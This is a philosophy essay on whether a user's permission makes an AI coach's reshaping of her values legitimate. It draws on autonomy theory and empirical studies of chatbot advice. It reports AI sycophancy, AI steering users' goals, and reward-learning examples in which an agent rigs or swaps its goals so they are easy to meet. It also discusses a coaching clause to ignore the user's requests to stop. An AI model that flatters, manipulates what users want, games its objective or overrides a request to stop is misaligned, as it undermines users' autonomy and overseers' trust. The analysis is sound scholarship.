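Christman's later *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* instead makes autonomy depend on whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on it in light of how it arose. Being alienated means wanting to reject the trait and feeling constricted by it, as if by an outside force, which is more than mild regret. His example is a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disown the devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous. But disliking a trait's history doesn't by itself amount to alienation, since someone can think that her parents were too strict and still accept the person she became.

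Christman's test gives sensible results for the five versions. If Nadia sees the original notes beside the doctored ones and recoils from her new opinion of promotion, that opinion fails the test. In the regret version, her values fail at once. The changes that began with her sleep pass the test. The test doesn't require permission, but permission may affect the result, since people probably find it easier to accept a history they chose.

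To guard against manufactured approval, Christman also requires that the reflection not result from distorting factors that guarantee a particular answer, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves little room for questions. This would rule out Nadia's approval if the coach had trained her to laugh off every doubt. But ordinary coaching makes approval more likely without guaranteeing it, and Christman doesn't say how much more likely is too much. He can't exclude all distortion, because he accepts that everyone's self-reflection is somewhat distorted.

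Christman himself discusses an objection drawn from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*. Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else, and his Christian upbringing tells him that the love is wrong. When he reflects, he recoils from the feeling that is most truly his. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, calls this "authentic alienation" and argues that theories based on endorsement or non-alienation all struggle with it. Like Jude, the Nadia who regrets her coaching may reject her new contentment because she was brought up to think that a woman who stops competing has wasted her education. Alienation is strong but fallible evidence that a value isn't one's own.

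Mele's approach depends less on how Nadia feels in July. On views like his, which De Marco and Cyr call bypassing views, Sally's new values are a problem partly because she acquired them in a way that bypassed her capacities to assess, endorse and sustain values. This can happen without a manipulator. Natalie, another of their characters, changes just as Sally did because of a strange electromagnetic storm over her house, and she seems no more responsible than Sally. The approach is useful against manufactured approval because one doesn't have to trust Nadia's verdict on the result before asking whether the coach gave her a chance to judge what it was doing.

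The main difficulty is that many everyday influences bypass people's judgement. Mele's example is Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him a resistible urge to snack, and he gives in about 5% of the time. It is implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a biscuit depends on whether the urge came from the messages or arose in the normal way. Bypassing alone therefore can't make an attitude or action someone else's doing, and defenders of the bypassing view have to explain when it matters.

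This makes a coach hard to judge, because most of what it does is closer to Carl's urges than to Sally's operation. A well-timed message or a warm tone of voice changes very little by itself. But hundreds of small influences in the same direction could change what Nadia is committed to, whereas Carl's urges leave his commitment intact.

Gideon Yaffe's theory helps explain why the direction matters. Yaffe argues that someone who wants you to respond to reasons in a certain way will keep track of you and put you back on course if you stray. Bad luck can shape you just as much, but it won't correct you, so it leaves more possible lives open. De Marco and Cyr reply that this can't explain every case, since the psychologists could die straight after operating on Sally and she would be no freer. But the theory does fit coaching. If Nadia became absorbed in a case in April, a coach would try to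 talk her out of it, which a broken router couldn't do.

### When permission does most work

Nadia's permission carries the most weight if it names both the change she wants and the kinds of method she accepts. She should also know something about the value before she commits to six months, perhaps from trying two weeks of phone-free dinners. And the coaching has to leave her able to discover that she was mistaken.

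Someone who gives an AI coach permission to change her values should also be able to withdraw it. Chwang observes that a person who agreed yesterday to sell his Beatles albums may have less claim to change his mind today than one who agreed to have sex, because in intimate matters a present refusal typically outweighs an earlier agreement. Changing what a person cares about seems more like the intimate case than the sale.

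Under these conditions, permission can help Nadia interpret her mixed feelings, as well as protect the company from complaints. Suppose that in September, with the coach off since July and its methods fully explained to her, she loves her evenings at home but still feels a pang when the firm announces its new partners. She isn't alienated from her new values, but she isn't quite at ease with them. If she chose this trade with a clear head in January, she has some reason to see the pang as an expected part of it. If she had never asked for the change, the same pang would give her more reason to wonder whether the coach had taken something from her.

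## Do AI systems influence what people ask to become?

Nadia's message in January began the coaching, but her wish to change may have begun earlier, in the setup chat. If she had typed only that she was tired, the coach could have suggested the goal. It could have framed the alternatives by describing dinner at home warmly and listing the hours that partners work. It could also have drafted the terms, including the clause about ignoring her for six months, so that she only had to click "agree".

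This influence doesn't require bad intentions. Any chatbot that tries to help a tired lawyer will suggest something and must choose how to describe it.

### How often people hand over such questions

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, from March and April 2026, and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automated classifier marked about 38,000 of these (6%) as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they themselves should do. Health and wellness made up 27% of the requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Personal development was a separate category and was not among the top four.

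The classifier identified questions such as "Should I take the job?", so these figures don't measure how many people asked what they should want. Anthropic also says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

Claude's replies were sycophantic (they agreed with or praised the user too much) in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't. If Claude told Nadia that her hours were the problem and she insisted that it was her husband, Claude might well come to agree with her. She would then be influencing the AI, though she might take its agreement as independent support. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance.

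Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which people hand their judgement to the AI. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated reliance on the AI for value judgements as moderate if someone regularly relied on it to say what is right or wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person, and as severe if they trusted only the AI's moral guidance. They rated reliance on the AI for decisions in a similar way, from repeatedly asking "what should I do" about important matters to leaving choices in many areas of life to the AI.

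Researchers found that users handed over value judgements to the AI to a moderate or severe degree in 7,883 conversations, about 0.5% of the sample, and handed over decisions and actions to that degree in 13,172, about 0.9%. Severe cases were much rarer, at roughly one conversation in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions, according to a summary of the research, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*.

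Most of the value judgements were about other people, such as whether a partner was manipulative. The next most common were about whether the user had behaved well. Users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, and they seldom disputed it. But asking for a verdict doesn't show that the AI changed what someone valued, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an adviser can be harmless. They therefore call what they measured "potential".

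They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs, often expressions of regret, of having judged or acted against their own values. People seem to like being told what to think or do until they regret the result, although users who rate conversations may not be typical.

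Companies train the models behind AI coaches partly on what people prefer. If Nadia gave her setup chat a thumbs-up for telling her what was wrong with her life, training on that rating could encourage the same behaviour with other users. But this effect may be weaker than the raw ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to like them, on 360 artificial conversations. Choosing the replies it scored highest made little difference to how often Claude took over the user's judgement.

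### Suggesting the goal

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would adopt a goal that an AI had thought of. They asked 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, to describe an important decision they hadn't yet made between two options, such as law school or medical school. Most participants then spent about seven to ten minutes talking with one or more "future selves". Each represented the participant thirty years later, after taking a particular path. It appeared as an animated, aged portrait and spoke a language model's words in a copy of the participant's voice.

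One group of 40 participants each met three future selves. Two had each taken one of the participant's own options, and the third had taken a path that the system invented from the participant's stated goals and values. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet a professor of bioengineering. Afterwards, 20.0% of this group chose the invented path. In a control group of 37 who thought the decision over without an AI, 2.7% chose something outside their original two options (p = 0.019).

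That is eight people against one, and the control group never heard of a third option. The comparison therefore shows that people sometimes take up a suggestion, but not that the talking portrait helped, since a typed sentence might have worked as well. The suggestion may also have been a good one, because it drew on what the participants said they cared about. A perceptive friend might likewise have told Nadia that she would be happier if she cared less about rank.

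*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of whether people act on an AI's suggestions after the conversation ends. The researchers ran it for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to different kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

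Judging by the hobby group's figure, many people will try a chatbot's suggestion, or at least say they did, when little depends on it. But participants were not clearly more cautious when more depended on it, since more than 60% of those given high-stakes advice still reported following it. They were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This was only a correlation, but it is relevant here because people are less likely to have already considered a surprising suggestion.

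Giving the model personal details, such as answers to questions about the person's problem, raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in products that remember many conversations. A coach would have that kind of memory, but it is unclear whether this would make Nadia more receptive or just improve the advice.

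Following the advice did not make people better off than chatting about hobbies. Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight afterwards, and the two groups did not differ at the follow-up. So if Nadia takes up her coach's suggestion, that alone is little evidence that it suits her.

The trial also didn't separate advice about goals from advice about how to reach them. Someone who asks an AI how to sleep better and buys thicker curtains on its advice hasn't acquired a new goal. People may be harder to persuade about what matters. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its reasons were poor. This is reassuring about bad arguments, but different coaches could give Nadia equally good reasons to care less about rank or to care more.

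### Describing the alternatives

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had some participants meet only one future self. Of those who met the future self from their first option, 18.4% switched to that option, compared with 8.1% of the control group. Of those who met the future self from their second option, 15.4% switched to that option. The paper gives the control group's figure for this second switch as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another.

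The p-values for these one-sided effects were 0.068 and 0.054, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the abstract calls the effects significant. For the first option, the difference was seven out of 38 people against three out of 37. The experiment is weak evidence that a vivid, one-sided description pushes people toward what it describes, though such an effect would be unsurprising.

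Showing people both futures had a clearer effect, with 34.2% switching from one option to the other, compared with 10.8% of the control group (p = 0.015). They switched in both directions, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend balanced presentation for this reason. But the system described every path as turning out well, and hearing two such accounts may unsettle a choice without improving it. Across the experiment, people who changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through.

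*Possible You*, a study of 209 people who explored careers with AI-generated future selves, found a related trade-off. Seeing several possible selves made people feel they had more options, while exploring just one made them more committed to it. A company that wants users to finish its programme therefore has a reason to show Nadia only one possible July, in which she is relaxed and at home. In the UCLA Anderson Review's report on the future-selves experiment, the researchers acknowledge this kind of danger, such as someone programming a future self to promote particular investments.

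An AI can also slant a description just by agreeing with the user's account. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the AI to endorse what the person had done and another to disapprove.

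People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship by apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing something about their own behaviour. Both effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts and a single written reply. Yet people trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again. In one of these experiments, telling people that the reply came from an AI and not a human did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

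The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the results. Suppose Nadia misses a school concert and tells a chatbot about it. If it replies that her firm left her no choice, she may conclude that she doesn't need to change, whereas if it asks how her daughter felt, she may start looking for a coach. Flattery can therefore stop a wish to change from forming. If she has already said she wants to change, an agreeable AI may praise the idea before she has thought it through.

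Cheng and colleagues had no neutral AI for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore show that an endorsing AI and a disapproving one leave people with different judgements, but not how much each contributed to the difference. It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, so some people who became less willing to apologize may not have owed an apology.

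### Drafting the terms

Whoever writes the first draft of a coaching agreement decides how long it lasts, what counts as progress and what happens when the user objects. Nadia could edit a draft, but she would first have to notice that "ignore requests to stop" covers calm requests as well as late-night ones. Using "ambition" instead of "rank" would also widen the project to include her pride in doing good work.

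None of these studies had people agree to terms that an AI had written. The nearest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that when people delegated actions to the AI, it most often wrote something for them to use as it stood. Users asked for messages to partners, job applications and legal documents, and many seemed to use the text unchanged. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that the AI had written or coached, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and relatives, and then regretted it, with some saying "it wasn't me".

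Signs that people had acted against their own values in this way appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, because they could detect regret only if the user came back to the same conversation and expressed it. Regret would be even harder to detect with an agreement like Nadia's, because she won't discover what her clause does until she tries to stop, whereas someone who sends a badly judged message to a former partner may get a painful reply within minutes.

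The goal-setting experiment discussed earlier let a chatbot make suggestions, but it didn't test whether people who start from an AI's draft accept stricter terms than they would have written themselves. Researchers could test this by showing everyone in a group an AI's draft, but first asking half of them to write down when they should be free to quit. They could then compare the clauses about quitting that each half accepts.

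### What the studies measured

The experiments were short, and most recorded what people said they would do.

| Study | Route it bears on | Contact with the AI | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Suggesting the goal; describing the alternatives | About 7 to 10 minutes | Preferred option straight afterwards |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Suggesting the goal | 20 minutes | Whether people said they had followed advice, 2 to 3 weeks later |
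| Cheng and colleagues | Describing the alternatives | One reply, or eight turns of chat | Judgements and intentions straight afterwards |
| Sharma and colleagues | Drafting, but of messages and plans | Single conversations of any length | Ratings, and regret expressed in the conversation |

A coach that talked to Nadia every day for a month before proposing an agreement would have far more opportunity to influence her. Small effects might add up, or she might learn to discount its enthusiasm. The experiments can't show which is more likely. They also used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may flatter less but persuade better.

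More importantly, none of these studies directly measured second-order preferences. Choosing medical school over law school is a first-order choice, even if the person choosing also hopes to become more caring. Cheng and colleagues came closest by asking about people's willingness to change their own behaviour, but Nadia could be willing to leave work earlier without wanting to care less about rank.

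This would not be difficult to measure directly. Before any conversation with the AI, researchers could ask people how much they care about rank and how much they would like to care about it, then randomly assign some of them to an ordinary setup chat and ask both questions again. If people wanted to care less about rank after the chat but still cared about it as much as before, the chat would have changed what they wanted to want before any coaching began. A follow-up a month later, with no further contact, would show whether the new wish lasted.

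## What is the permission worth if the AI helped to shape it?

Suppose the coach did suggest Nadia's goal. She came for help with tiredness, and the coach noticed how often she mentioned the partners and told her she might care too much about rank. This had never occurred to her. She thought about it for a weekend, decided the coach was right, and on Monday gave it the same permission as before, including the clause about ignoring her for six months.

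Nobody lied to her, and she could have said no. But the company can no longer cite a wish she had before she started using its product.

### The regress of permission

According to the authorization claim, Nadia's values in July are hers because she permitted the coaching in January. This is true only if the permission was hers too. She gave it because she wanted to care less about rank, and that wish came from the coach's suggestion. If she needs a further permission to own the wish, she must have agreed even earlier to let software comment on her character, and one can ask where that willingness came from.

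Appealing to a person's higher-order preferences doesn't show that the permission is free of the AI's influence, because those preferences can be shaped too. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) describes a gay man in a deeply religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women. He then comes to prefer being someone with that preference, and so on at every level, because each preference adapts to what his community allows. Agreement among a person's preferences at every level can therefore be a sign of very thorough influence.

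Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the same problem in recommender systems. They would like a system to predict how an item will change a user's preferences and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. But they concede that the system could first change the user's preferences about their own preferences, and then get permission for the other changes. They don't know how easy this would be.

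*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of reply to the regress. Structural replies, such as Harry Frankfurt's, are based on how a person's attitudes fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning the absence of restlessness or resistance about them. Nadia may be satisfied in this sense by Monday. But a coach that can persuade her to want something can probably also make her feel settled about it, so her calm is weak evidence that the wish is her own.

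Procedural replies, such as Dworkin's, Christman's and Mele's, look at how the attitudes arose. They seem more promising, because a process can leave someone able to judge for herself even if she never gave permission for it. If so, we have to explain what makes an influence on a wish acceptable without relying on the person's agreement to it.

### Two philosophers and a scheduler

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a simple example of the problem in *Humans are not agents*. Someone doesn't want to live past a hundred, but each year they want to live another year. We could ask which preference they would like to prevail, but people often have no settled view, and how we ask can influence their answer.

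Suppose we schedule this person's appointments and must send them to one of two philosophers. Professor R. T. Long will advise them to follow their long-term preferences, and Paul Kurtz will advise them to follow their short-term ones. Whichever philosopher they meet, they will argue, accept the advice, and never change their mind. We therefore determine their meta-preference when we choose the philosopher. We can't make that choice by doing what the person wants, because what they want depends on whom they meet. Armstrong adds that an AI that helps people while learning their preferences will have many opportunities of this kind.

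Nadia's coach can influence her goal through the questions it asks in the setup chat. A question about her hours may lead her to conclude that she cares too much about rank, while a question about whether the firm appreciates her may lead her to conclude that she should fight harder for promotion. The coach has to ask something, and if it can predict where each question will lead, it is in effect choosing her goal.

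*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this mathematically for AI systems that learn their goal while already acting on it. In its example, a child who will become a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to be and treats the answer as final.

| What the parents would say | What choosing a parent does | Name for the process |
| --- | --- | --- |
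| They agree, and the child doesn't know on what | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Settles the career | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Leaves the odds at 50:50, but can change the answer | Unriggable but influenceable |

In the example, banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, so a child who knows what each parent will say has a reason to ask the mother. A coach that gets credit for meeting users' goals has a similar reason to steer them toward goals that are easy to meet. For example, helping Nadia feel better about missing a promotion may be easier than helping her get one.

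An influenceable process can go wrong even if nobody can change the odds of each outcome. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and should want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it will want its opponent to win. It will still want white to win half the time and black the other half, but it can now achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier. A coach could similarly persuade contented lawyers to seek promotion and an equal number of ambitious ones to give it up, and an auditor who checked only how many users asked for less ambition would not notice.

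Armstrong's philosophers are unrealistically persuasive, since most people can change their minds after one conversation. How much control a real coach has over what people want to want is an open empirical question.

### Four views of Nadia's permission

One could say that the coach's suggestion voids her permission. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) offers the best support for a similar view. Enoch describes a teenager who wants above all to compose music but comes to prefer philosophy. If she changed because she found that she lacked the talent, and she then lets you take her instruments, you are not stealing them. But if she changed because someone lied to her about her prospects, her permission may not have the full force of consent. Enoch thinks this is true even if you weren't the one who lied.

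Enoch's general claim is that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice toward the person shaped it in the appropriate way. An injustice that is only incidental to the preference doesn't count. For example, if a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years and the captive comes to love playing, the love of music can still be the captive's own. Enoch also thinks autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it shaped the preference.

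On this account, Nadia's permission is weaker if the coach invented a statistic about unhappy partners. An honest remark about how often she mentions them doesn't seem to wrong her. Objecting that shaping people's deepest wishes for profit is itself an injustice risks a circularity that Pettigrew finds in Enoch's account. Pettigrew imagines a society perfectly designed to give people the preferences it will then satisfy. Whether it is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences are suspect, which in turn depends on whether the society is oppressive. A coach that suggests a wish and then fulfils it is a small version of this society. To break the circle, we need to identify some wrong independently of the resulting wish, as we can with a lie.

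Pettigrew also doubts that injustice always has this effect. In one example, a gay man who prizes self-sufficiency joins an activist group because he can't overcome homophobia alone, and over time he comes to value collective action for its own sake. Oppression shaped that preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that choices based on it lack autonomy. If a preference shaped by injustice can still support autonomous choices, then surely one shaped by an AI's suggestion can too.

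The opposite view is that the AI's influence changes nothing, because other people have shaped every wish anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy describes "coherentist" theories, on which people govern themselves when their motives fit their own point of view, wherever that point of view came from. If Nadia's wish fits her other values, it is as fully hers as if she had thought of it herself. Enoch agrees that nobody's preferences are fully self-created. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an outside origin is enough to discredit a wish, but it doesn't follow that all origins are equally good. The encyclopedia also describes the opposing intuition that if people's education left them unable to question their own attitudes, their "programmers" would be governing them.

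Pettigrew's essay on the Blog of the APA helps explain the difference. Holt has never wanted children but agrees to have one under unjust pressure from society and a partner. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenting. Imaginative play, which once looked dull, now looks like a way to form a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks that consent is fully effective, because Holt's new preferences came from paying attention to parenting itself. He contrasts this with a patient who agrees to risky surgery because everything around her, from schools to films, has taught her that an unproductive life is worthless. She may be free to decide for herself, but she lacks the alternative ways of thinking she would need to decide well.

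This favors a coach that gets Nadia to spend some evenings at home and then asks what she thinks, over one that sends her articles about burnout. But a coach can steer attention too. If it arranges three relaxed dinners and never asks her to notice how absorbed she is in court, she will have attended closely to only one side of her life.

On a third view, the permission's worth depends entirely on whether the influence was covert, which for Colburn means that it would stop explaining her wish if she knew about it. The coach's remark passes this test, since she can say, "It pointed this out, and I agreed." But the test can miss cases like Armstrong's example, where the person might learn that the scheduler picked Professor Long to produce this result and still find his arguments convincing. The influence then wasn't covert, even though the scheduler decided the outcome. Ashton and Franklin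 likewise think that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and how it works.

On the remaining view, the permission counts if Nadia would have formed the same wish with a different adviser. Armstrong's person fails this test, because Paul Kurtz would have left them with the opposite wish. An advantage of the test is that it detects the scheduler's control even when every conversation is honest.

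The test is too strict as a test of ownership, though. Someone who loves chemistry because of one gifted teacher might have studied law under a different one, but her love of chemistry is still her own. It is also hard to say who the different adviser should be. Another coach built on the same model would probably agree with the first, while a recruiter for a rival law firm would disagree regardless of what was good for Nadia. The test is more useful for deciding how much her permission reveals about her. Her permission reflects something about her if almost any adviser would have left her wanting to care less about rank, but it mostly reflects the coach if only this coach would have done so.

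### Are parents and teachers any different?

Parents and teachers suggest things for people to want all the time. Kanwal and Tran point out that Aristotle wanted moral education to shape desire through habit, and that many institutions still regard developing values such as fairness and tolerance as part of their job. A good teacher often proposes an aim that the student had never considered and can't yet fully appreciate. So an AI coach isn't special because it suggests a preference, or because the person doesn't yet fully understand what it suggests.

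It may matter more that the same party shapes both the wish and the outcome. A teacher who inspires a pupil to study chemistry doesn't usually run the university that admits her. Nadia's coach suggests the goal, does the coaching and reports on her progress, so nobody else checks its first diagnosis. Parents of young children have almost as much control, and people worry when a family or sect cuts a child off from everyone else.

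A piano teacher, like a company selling an AI coach, earns more if the customer decides to continue. But the teacher knows when she is talking a pupil into another term. If a company trains its coach on data about which users subscribe, the coach may end up giving more diagnoses that take six months to treat, even though nobody at the company decided that it should.

Nadia's mother may predict her better than any software can, but she has raised only a few children. A coach's maker could learn from thousands of chats which remark leads a tired lawyer to sign up, and Armstrong's scheduler needs this kind of knowledge.

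Parents also repeat themselves for years, so repetition alone doesn't distinguish the coach's influence from theirs. But children usually also hear from grandparents, friends and teachers who disagree with their parents. If Nadia discusses her character only with the coach, she keeps hearing one view. A popular coach might also make the same suggestion to lawyers across the country, whereas different parents push their children in different directions.

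Parents also have an excuse that the coach lacks, because small children can't choose their own values and somebody has to influence them. Nadia already has values and came to the coach for help with tiredness. The comparison shows that a suggestion needn't void her permission, but not that a company may influence an adult as freely as we allow parents to influence a child.

### Permission as evidence

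If permission matters because it shows what someone wanted, we can estimate how much a persuasive coach weakens it. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a tired lawyer like Nadia wanted to care less about rank independently of the coach. Of those who did, 90% give permission. Of those who didn't, 10% give it anyway, perhaps to be agreeable. The probability that someone who gives permission wanted the change independently is then

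(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

Now suppose the coach can secure permission from 80% of the people who didn't want the change independently:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

These invented numbers are easier to picture with 100 lawyers.

| | Ordinary coach | Persuasive coach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted the change independently and give permission | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
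| Didn't, but give permission | 7 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Share of permissions that reflect an independent wish | 79% | 33% |

With the persuasive coach, permission raises the probability that a person had wanted the change only from 0.30 to 0.33. If the coach could persuade 90% of those who hadn't wanted it, permission would be no evidence, because they would be as likely to give it as those who had. Asking the 83 people who give permission whether they are sincere wouldn't help, since all of them may be.

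The calculation is about where the wish came from, not whether it is good. Some of the 56 may have needed someone to point out a problem they had missed, and may be better off for it. But the company would need other evidence to show this, such as how similar people fared a year after the coaching ended.

### Permission as consent

People who treat permission as consent can accept all these numbers and still think that Nadia's permission is valid, because consent doesn't depend on being evidence of a person's earlier wishes. If a shop assistant's compliment persuades someone to buy a coat, the coat is theirs, even if they hadn't planned to buy one.

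Enoch explains this power by appealing to the value of autonomy. People couldn't have much control over their lives if their agreement made no difference to what others may do to them. He also thinks that ignoring someone's choice can violate her sovereignty, her right to make the final decision, even when injustice has shaped her preference. So if a regulator cancelled Nadia's agreement because it had only a 0.33 chance of reflecting an independent wish, she could reasonably object that the decision was hers to make.

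Treating permission as consent doesn't fully excuse the company. A lie could still weaken Nadia's agreement, and consent can cover less than it seems to. Enoch observes that people often consent to one thing *rather than another*. Someone who picks the best of several bad options has agreed to it over the others, but hasn't agreed to having only those options. If the coach presented Nadia with a choice between staying exhausted and caring less about rank, she agreed to the coaching rather than exhaustion, and may never have considered moving to a firm with shorter hours.

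### Six remedies

Several safeguards could make a permission worth more when the AI has helped to shape it. The AI can influence the permission by suggesting the goal, describing the alternatives or drafting the terms, and different safeguards address each of these.

Nadia could write down what she wants to change before she opens the app. This guards against the coach suggesting a goal and later treating it as hers. Ashton and Franklin describe a related proposal, in which a recommender system works from the preferences a user would have had without it, and so has no incentive to change the user's actual preferences.

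If her record mentions only tiredness, however, it doesn't show whether she was content with her ambition or had never thought about it. The questions she is asked also matter because, as Franklin and colleagues note, people often settle conflicts between their preferences based on how the issue is presented. A record can also hold her to preferences she has good reason to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should take account of "legitimate" changes in people's moral preferences, and that some later decisions reflect better-formed preferences than earlier ones. Ashton and Franklin object to the technical proposal on similar grounds, since some users welcome the changes that a system causes. The record also doesn't control how the coach describes her options or drafts the agreement.

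**A second adviser** with nothing to gain from the coaching could make the case for ambition, or ask whether the problem is really the firm. This mainly counters one-sided descriptions, but it may also expose a poor diagnosis. If the second adviser cut the persuasive coach's success rate from 80% to 40% among people who hadn't wanted the change, the share of permissions reflecting an independent wish would rise from 33% to 49%.

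A second adviser could come too late to change Nadia's mind. Armstrong's person never changes their mind after meeting the first philosopher, so meeting a second makes no difference. Tossing a coin to decide whom Nadia meets first would stop the company from choosing the order, but her wish could still depend on the toss. It would be better for her to hear both advisers before either asks her to decide. Even then, two advisers built on the same model may share the same blind spots, and an adviser whose job is to disagree may be no more reliable than the coach.

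A human witness could ask Nadia to explain the agreement in her own words before it takes effect. This is the best protection against badly drafted terms. If the witness asked, "What happens if you calmly change your mind in month four?", Nadia might notice what her clause does.

A witness is much less useful when the coach suggested the goal. The independent expert in the Dutch psychiatric procedure checks whether someone can weigh their own interests, and Nadia plainly can. She would describe her wish clearly and mean it, as would the other lawyers whom the coach persuaded. Giving the witness the full setup chat would help, because it shows who first mentioned rank. The witness should also have no stake in the result, which probably rules out Nadia's husband and her boss.

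A two-week wait before the agreement starts would protect Nadia from decisions she makes while exhausted, or while a vivid description of evenings at home is fresh in her mind. It would also give her time to reread the terms.

The wait gives passing moods time to fade, but it doesn't help much if the coach keeps talking to her, because the coach then has two more weeks to persuade her. Even without contact, a suggestion can outlast the conversation, as in the British trial of personal advice, so a wish that the coach has firmly instilled will still be there when the wait ends.

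Permission could lapse after a month unless Nadia renews it. This would limit the damage from long or careless terms and let her decide again once she knows what the coaching is like.

But by the time Nadia decides whether to renew, the coach will have had a month to influence her. Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement has the same weakness. Enoch thinks people can make a suspect preference their own by endorsing it later, perhaps with a full understanding of what was wrong with its origin. He adds that the motives behind this endorsement must not be suspect in the same way, which brings back the regress. A renewal form could at least show Nadia the message in which the coach first suggested the goal, and ask for her decision after a week without coaching. If she does nothing, the coaching should end.

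Giving Nadia the right to stop at any time removes the most dangerous of the drafted terms and makes every earlier mistake easier to correct. But the coach can still suggest goals and slant descriptions, and she loses the protection she wanted against quitting on a bad evening. A separate email lock could provide some of that protection.

The value of the right to stop also depends on Nadia still being able to see a reason to use it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI acting on someone's stated goal could gradually narrow their capacity to revise that goal, and that platforms can make leaving psychologically difficult. If the coach teaches Nadia to treat every doubt as a product of her old ambition, she may never stop the coaching. The right therefore protects her best in the first few weeks, before the coaching has much influence on whether she would want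 to stop.
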